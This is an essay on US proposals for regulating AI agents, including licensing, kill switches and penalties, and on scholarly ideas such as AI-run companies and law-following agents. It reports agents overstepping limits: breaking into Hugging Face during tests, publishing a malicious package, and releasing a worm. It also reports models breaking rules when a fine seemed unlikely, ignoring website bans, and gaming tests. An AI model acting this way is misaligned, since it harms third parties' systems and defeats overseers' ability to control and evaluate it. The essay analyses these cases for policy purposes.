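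The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would license inspectors rather than models. Large developers would have to register, publish a safety framework and pass an annual audit, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary could suspend a company's work only if the work posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The text of the July bill, published by Rep. Trahan's office as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage.

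The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the July version of the bill a "visibility bill at heart". Trahan has since rewritten the bill without Obernolte's support. The new version would override only weaker state laws, but it still sets no binding federal safety standards.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act deals with systems that are already running. It would require developers to be able to halt a model, cut off users and shut the whole system down. The Department of Homeland Security could order anything from slowing a model to a full shutdown, and firms would have to preserve the model's weights and other records for investigators (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). A shutdown could stop a developer's agents from releasing more worms, but not a worm that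 ran by itself on strangers' machines and no longer needed the model.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed licensing AI companies as well as their riskiest products. Under her National AI Charter Act, which is still an outline, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need one from a new authority. Charters would need reapproval every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the outline does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether the start-up in the coding example would need a charter.

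The November 2026 election improved the prospects for such laws, but Trump could veto them. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* explains that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and up to 290 in the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, so they would need many Republican votes.

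### Accidents before the trigger

A rule that applied only to releases would not have covered the best-documented accidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and one of the two models they ran on was a prototype that the firm never meant to release. Anthropic's model also published a malicious package during a test.

The AI Kill Switch Act has this gap even though its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, so the exclusion makes sense for misbehaviour that stays inside a test, but much less sense once the agent is attacking somebody else's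 computers.

Legislators can make controls apply before a model is released. The SAFE AI Act covers internal deployment, though its final wording would have to make clear whether that includes test runs. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments before firms train advanced models or deploy them internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a firm could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

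Even with an early trigger, somebody has to run a model in a test environment to find out whether it will break out, and that is how OpenAI's agents escaped. The authority would therefore have to license the test site as well as the model. American laboratories already have to register with the government before they may keep certain dangerous pathogens, whether or not they plan to sell anything. A similar rule for AI could require test machines with no route to the internet and someone on duty with the power to stop a run. Jayapal's outline would use isolated government facilities, which would need better isolation than OpenAI's test environment had.

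### What an inspector can find out

A short inspection can easily miss a rare fault. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. If a new model misbehaved at that rate, an inspector who watched 1,000 runs would have roughly a 2 per cent chance of seeing it. Inspectors can improve their odds by setting tasks likely to provoke the behaviour, such as the apparently impossible ones that led OpenAI's agents to look for answers elsewhere. But they have to work out which tasks to set, and a firm that has run the model for months will have a better idea of what to try.

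Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His American AI Security Act, introduced with Representative Mike Lawler, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model, and another 30 if necessary. According to MeriTalk, the developer could generally deploy the model only after following the agency's recommendations, but could also deploy it if the agency missed its deadline.

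This protects developers from endless delay, but it also means that an understaffed agency would let models through unexamined. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a different proposal on similar grounds. Under that proposal, a government office could test models but not block them, and developers could release a model if the tests ran late. The institute concluded that this control "binds in proportion to" the office's capacity. If the default were refusal, a shortage of staff would instead delay useful models, which seems the smaller mistake for agents that might release something with irreversible effects.

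Aviation shows what can go wrong when a regulator depends on the firm it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the plane's flight-control software. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the whole fleet, and American airlines could not fly the plane again for 20 months. The grounding worked because the planes were easy to find and could not copy themselves.

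### Who needs no licence

Most of these measures apply only to the largest developers. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. It covers a firm that offers such a system to others only if the firm earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The original FRONTIER Act would give the lightest duties to companies that only use AI tools built by others, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The start-up in the coding example would therefore probably need no permission to give its agents an account on a public registry, even though that decision made the release possible, and the developer of the AI it used might have passed every test.

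Open-weight models are harder to control through licensing. An authority can refuse to let a developer publish the weights, but withdrawing permission after people have downloaded them achieves very little. A developer in another country may never apply for a licence. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would bar Chinese open-weight models from American government devices, which would protect those devices but wouldn't stop a criminal from running the same models at home. An American licensing requirement could keep foreign firms out of the American market, but a worm released abroad would still reach American computers.

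### Penalties for ignoring the rules

Licensing only works if firms comply, and they may need the threat of a penalty to do so. As with an endangerment offence, a penalty for running agents without a licence is easier to impose than a penalty for an accident, because an inspector can catch the firm before any accident happens.

The penalty still has to exceed what the firm gains. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A firm with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so even the lower maximum would exceed its daily revenue. But a firm with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $27 million a day, and might be tempted to keep a profitable model running while its lawyers argued the case. Losing its licence would probably deter such a firm more than the fine.

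Neither threat does much to deter somebody who plans to release a worm once and disappear, because that person has no licence to lose. Licensing can make the crime harder only indirectly, by keeping dangerous models away from unvetted people.

### The case against licensing

Licensing delays good products as well as dangerous ones. A coding agent that could write a worm might also find the flaw that a worm would exploit, and licensing would delay that benefit while officials tested the agent. Trump has said that strong regulation would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN, and calls the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". His administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new safety rules.

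Liability alone doesn't delay a careful firm or require officials to understand a technology that changes every few months. It may well be enough for an agent that might delete a customer's files. It works much less well for a release whose damages could bankrupt the firm, because the firm then ignores most of the harm. The administration's use of export controls against Anthropic's models suggests that officials do not trust lawsuits alone when they think the danger is serious.

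Critics also worry that licensing would protect the largest firms from competition. A $2 million review would take 0.4 per cent of annual revenue from a company that earns $500 million, but 40 per cent from one that earns $5 million. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, makes a related argument that differing state laws cost smaller businesses most and may lead some services to leave a state altogether (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A single federal licence would remove the differences between states but not the cost of the review. Exempting small firms would be fairer to them, but it would also exempt start-ups that are careless with their agents' permissions.

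Large firms may also shape the rules. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under it, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that a catastrophe was foreseeable and imminent, with losses above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Requiring a judge's approval would protect firms against arbitrary officials. But an agent can finish its work in minutes, and the government would have to prove the danger before it could stop the release.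 Under a licence, the developer would have to prove that the model was safe.

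## What penalties on people leave uncovered, and proposals to bind the agent itself

An AI agent may do serious harm even if the firm behind it is easy to find, rich enough to pay and certain to lose in court. The threat of damages gives the firm a reason to take every precaution that is worth its cost, but some risk remains. Several scholars therefore want rules that act on the agent as well as on the people behind it.

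### If a court could punish only Wal-Mart

Arbel and colleagues make the case for binding the agent itself with the example of a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree. Suing Wal-Mart makes sense if a manager ordered the killings, but usually the company could neither foresee nor prevent them. The employee knows the plan, can monitor himself without effort, and can prevent the killings by not committing them. A legal system that could never penalize him would give up the easiest way of preventing the crime.

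In the coding example, the start-up would have to pay staff $400,000 a year to read everything its agents publish, and this would only halve the risk. The agent could have prevented the worm by leaving out a few lines of code. Under Calabresi's test, the agent is therefore the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, but it is also the only party a court cannot threaten.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that the responsible person cannot check each act as fast as the agent performs it, or pass the effect of a penalty back to the agent that quickly.

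A firm that has to pay for accidents it cannot prevent may run fewer agents, as the economics of vicarious liability predicts. Arbel and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that punishing a person who could not practicably have prevented the harm "supplies no deterrence".

But running fewer agents does not solve the whole problem. Suppose 2,000 firms have all adopted the approval step, each still has a 1 in 2,000 annual chance of releasing a worm that causes $1 billion in harm, and each earns $3 million a year from its agents. Each firm expects to pay $500,000 a year in damages and $400,000 for the approval step, so it keeps running its agents, which is the right decision by Shavell's standard. Together, the firms still release an average of one worm a year. Agents that never wrote worms would prevent that $1 billion in annual harm, but higher damages would not produce such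 agents if nobody knew how to build them.

### What a developer can do that an employer cannot

The obvious reply is that Wal-Mart hires adults whose characters are already formed, whereas a developer makes its agents. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that there will always be bad people, but they see no reason why there must be bad agents, because people can shape how agents behave and refuse to deploy the ones that fall short. An agent does nothing unless someone runs it, whereas a violent person can hurt people even if Wal-Mart doesn't hire him.

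The first half of this reply depends on how closely training controls the result. Arbel and colleagues describe training in stages, starting with a model that does little except predict the next piece of text. The developer then rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, and the model generalises from those examples. Arbel and colleagues compare this to scolding a puppy for urinating indoors, since the puppy may learn only to avoid the living room and still urinate in the bedroom. In another stage, the developer rewards the model for solving problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematical proofs. This teaches the model to try another approach when one fails. Customers want that persistence, but it could also lead a coding agent to invent a missing package.

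The developer chooses the training examples and rewards but not what the model learns from them. Arbel and colleagues cite a version of ChatGPT that learned to please users so much that it encouraged some users' dangerous ideas, which nobody at OpenAI had wanted.

A customer also cannot infer much from a developer's account of its training. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as a purchasing assistant for a fictional company. A state regulation required the company to buy from environmentally certified suppliers, but the cheapest of these charged $5,200 for an order of printer toner that an uncertified supplier sold for $2,800. Overall, the most obedient model complied about 90 per cent of the time and the least obedient about 44 per cent, and the developers' descriptions did not predict how often a model would comply. For instance, Nvidia and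 Google both describe training their models for work as agents, but when the prompt mentioned a small fine that the company would probably avoid, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super always complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied only 34 per cent of the time.

Developers do not know exactly what their training will produce, but a fairly simple test revealed large differences between models, and a start-up that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to run such a test before choosing one. The reply to the Wal-Mart argument is therefore convincing for common faults, but much weaker for a fault that appears once in tens of thousands of runs. The start-up could still decline to run the agent, but it is unlikely to do so because of a fault it has never seen.

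The reply also assumes that one developer made the agent. The commentator soniafpearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, points out that somebody may have retrained a model on new examples or merged it with another developer's model. In that case no single person shaped the agent's behaviour, and the person running the agent may understand that behaviour least.

### Companies run by AI agents

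Arbel and colleagues propose that the law threaten agents directly. This can work only if an agent has something to lose and the loss falls on the agent that misbehaved. They use "thick identity" to mean sorting AI systems into lasting units, each with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects whatever was pursuing the harmful goal. Thin identity only links an act to a human.

They propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued, and its owners' names would be on record. One agent would receive a secret digital key to the company's assets and could issue limited passes to other agents. In the story of the household with slow internet, one copy of Claude might get a pass to inspect the network settings without changing them, and another a pass to spend up to $100. Banks and other businesses would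 check each pass against a public registry. Anything an agent did with a valid pass would legally be the company's act, so the company could not avoid liability by blaming a rogue agent.

The threat depends on what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis. An agent needs money and computing power whatever its goal, so a court can make that goal harder to reach by taking them away. The agent with the key therefore has a reason to keep the company out of trouble and to give broad powers only to agents that share its goals. Some will misjudge this, but their companies will lose money and close, leaving the better-run ones. The government would not have to work out what any agent wants, or even how many agents a company contains. Leibo and colleagues similarly argue that AI systems with property can be deterred, as corporations are, because they have something to lose.

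On 29 May 2026 Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to create "automated companies" run entirely by AI agents. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the three scholars who devised the A-corp, welcomes the idea but not the details. The bill would make these companies pay for harm that their agents cause, but it provides no registry, digital keys or disclosure of owners, so a victim might not know which company to sue. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects to the whole idea because legal personhood could give AI broad access to financial and political systems. The scholars reply that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration at least gives courts an identifiable company with some assets. This reply addresses anonymity better than it addresses Harari's worry about power, since a successful A-corp would still accumulate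 wealth.

### An agent that has finished its task

The threat of losing assets deters only an agent that would have a use for them later. Arbel and colleagues themselves describe resources as a limit on "long term goals". Suppose the start-up had put its coding agent in charge of an A-corp with $2 million. The agent's only goal is to get some software running on forty machines, and it succeeds within twenty minutes. A year later a court takes the $2 million, but the agent no longer exists.

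An A-corp might still help if a longer-lived agent held the key and managed the company. That agent would have a reason to refuse the coding agent a pass to publish packages, much as the start-up's human managers do. This is redirected deterrence again, but an AI manager could be an improvement on a human one because it might check requests as fast as other agents make them. It would be deterred only if its goals included what happens to the company next year, and developers cannot be sure that training has given it such a goal.

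The assets are also less secure than the theory requires. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner might take the profits and close the company rather than let its agents spend money on their own goals. They also favour limited liability for owners. Under that rule, if a worm caused $1 billion in damage, the A-corp would lose its $2 million and the owner might lose nothing more, unless a court decided that the owner had underfunded the company for its risks.

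Self-propagating code weakens the argument further, because a worm runs on its victims' computers and doesn't need to buy computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect an agent that escapes without a registered company to have trouble buying it. They also promise to address "catastrophic one-shot harms", but none of the objections they then discuss deals with such harms directly.

There is also some evidence that a weak threat can make agents behave worse. In the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, the fine would have fallen on the company, so the test measured how models weigh a penalty on the people they work for. When the prompt stated only that the law required certified suppliers, ten of the twelve models always complied. When it added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, only five did. Compliance by Gemma 4 31B, another Google model, fell from 100 per cent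 to 48. Breaking the rule saved $2,400 for certain, which was more than the expected fine, so the models that switched were following Becker's formula. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study in which parents collected their children late more often after day-care centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price.

When investigators would struggle to trace a release, the chance of punishment is low. An agent that weighs that chance would then be more dangerous than one that simply obeys the rule.

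### Agents built to refuse

O'Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following AI", meaning agents whose makers design them to refuse illegal acts even when the user asks for one or would benefit from it. An AI henchman, by contrast, obeys the law only when that serves its user. The distinction comes from legal philosophy. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares only about what the courts will do to him, whereas the philosopher H.L.A. Hart described people who accept a rule as a guide to their own conduct. An agent does not need to accept the law in this way, as long as it behaves as if it did.

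O'Keefe and colleagues borrow the idea of regulating through design from the law professor Lawrence Lessig. A speed bump, for example, slows drivers whether or not they fear a fine. Training similarly shapes an agent before it starts, so an agent that exists for only twenty minutes can be as law-abiding as one that runs for years, even if nobody would catch it breaking the law. A law-following coding agent would recognise that its copying routine would enter computers without their owners' consent, and would leave the routine out or ask the freelancer first.

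This design also avoids some of the difficulty of proving that a person intended a break-in. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the rules for agents could drop the requirement of a guilty mind. A court or tester might ask only whether the agent did something forbidden when a reasonable person with the same information would have expected harm.

They do not demand perfect obedience, because obeying the law against murder matters more than obeying the law against jaywalking, and because agents, like people, must sometimes act when the law is uncertain. In doubtful cases an agent might predict how a court would rule, as American federal judges do when they apply state law. The agent would not be allowed to factor in its chances of bribing the judge or hiding the evidence.

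An agent that respects the law can still break it if it is mistaken about the facts. Anthropic's model recognised that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong, but it had concluded that everything was simulated. A stronger commitment to obeying the law might not have helped unless the model had also been more cautious about assuming that a system was simulated.

Current agents do not reliably follow the law unless told to. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested six agents, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on websites that prohibited automated copying. With neutral instructions, the agents obeyed the prohibition less than 5 per cent of the time. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) found that agents sometimes broke EU law while carrying out harmless requests. In *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), violations fell sharply when agents had instructions to respect copyright,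 but open-weight models chose protected material much more often when the user told them to ignore the law.

These results do not show that the same agents would release a worm. Many people who ignore a website's terms of use would not hack anyone, and in the copyright test, people given no instruction about the law did about as badly as the proprietary models. Newer models may also do better. The copyright results are encouraging for honest users, who can easily add an instruction to obey the law, but are of little use against a user who wants the agent to break it.

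### Who would have to build them

An agent cannot choose its own training, so the law has to make somebody else train it to obey. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that developers might have to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law, and that deployers might be strictly liable if the agents do not. They add that it might also be an offence to knowingly use a lawless agent, or even to possess one without a good reason. Krook similarly divides these duties among developers, deployers and users.

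This puts the burden back on people, so it has most of the weaknesses of punishing them. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise these weaknesses and doubt that penalties after an accident would be enough.

One advantage of a duty to build law-following agents over damages is that officials can test an agent before it has harmed anyone. O'Keefe and colleagues would require a minimum score on such a test before an agent could work in some high-stakes settings. But *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that models often find shortcuts that satisfy a measurement without achieving what it was supposed to measure, so a good score may not distinguish an agent that treats the law as binding from one that has learned to pass the test.

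O'Keefe and colleagues are more confident about requiring these tests for government agents than for private ones, where they worry about innovation and personal liberty. One of their examples shows why. A prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop the daily medicine that protects a prisoner's eyesight. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner cannot sue it because it is not a legal person. The medical staff were deceived, and the state may be immune from lawsuits. The prisoner may therefore have nobody to sue for the loss of their sight, even though everyone knows whose agent caused it.

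Some of their other ideas depend less on punishment. Government agents could refuse to deal with agents that lack a certificate of lawfulness, and the specialised chips that run advanced AI could block uncertified agents. Such chips might stop a lawless agent from writing a worm, but not the worm itself, which can run on an ordinary office computer.

### Harm that no penalty on people prevents

Harsher penalties do not deter people who want to cause harm and either accept the punishment or expect to avoid it. A terrorist who expects to die in prison may value the attack more than anything a court could take away. Officers who release a worm on their government's orders may expect protection, or even promotion. A law-following agent would refuse to help either of them, but this would stop the attack only if they could not get another model or remove the law-following training from this one.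 Preventing these attacks therefore depends more on who can obtain capable models, and on what those models will refuse to do, than on the sentence for using them.

Others, such as a stranger running an open-weight model at home, cannot be found or are beyond the reach of the courts. Making the model's developer liable instead can help only before the developer publishes the weights. Victims can easily find public bodies with legal immunity but may be unable to sue them.

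The remaining cases are acts that no available precaution would have stopped. The 2,000 careful firms would still release about one worm a year, even though all of them had responded to the threat of damages as intended. A higher penalty might persuade some of them to stop running agents, but that would also end the useful work those agents do. It could not make the other firms safer without a better precaution. Agents that refused to enter strangers' computers would be such a precaution if they also refused in situations nobody had thought to test, but developers cannot yet verify that they would.
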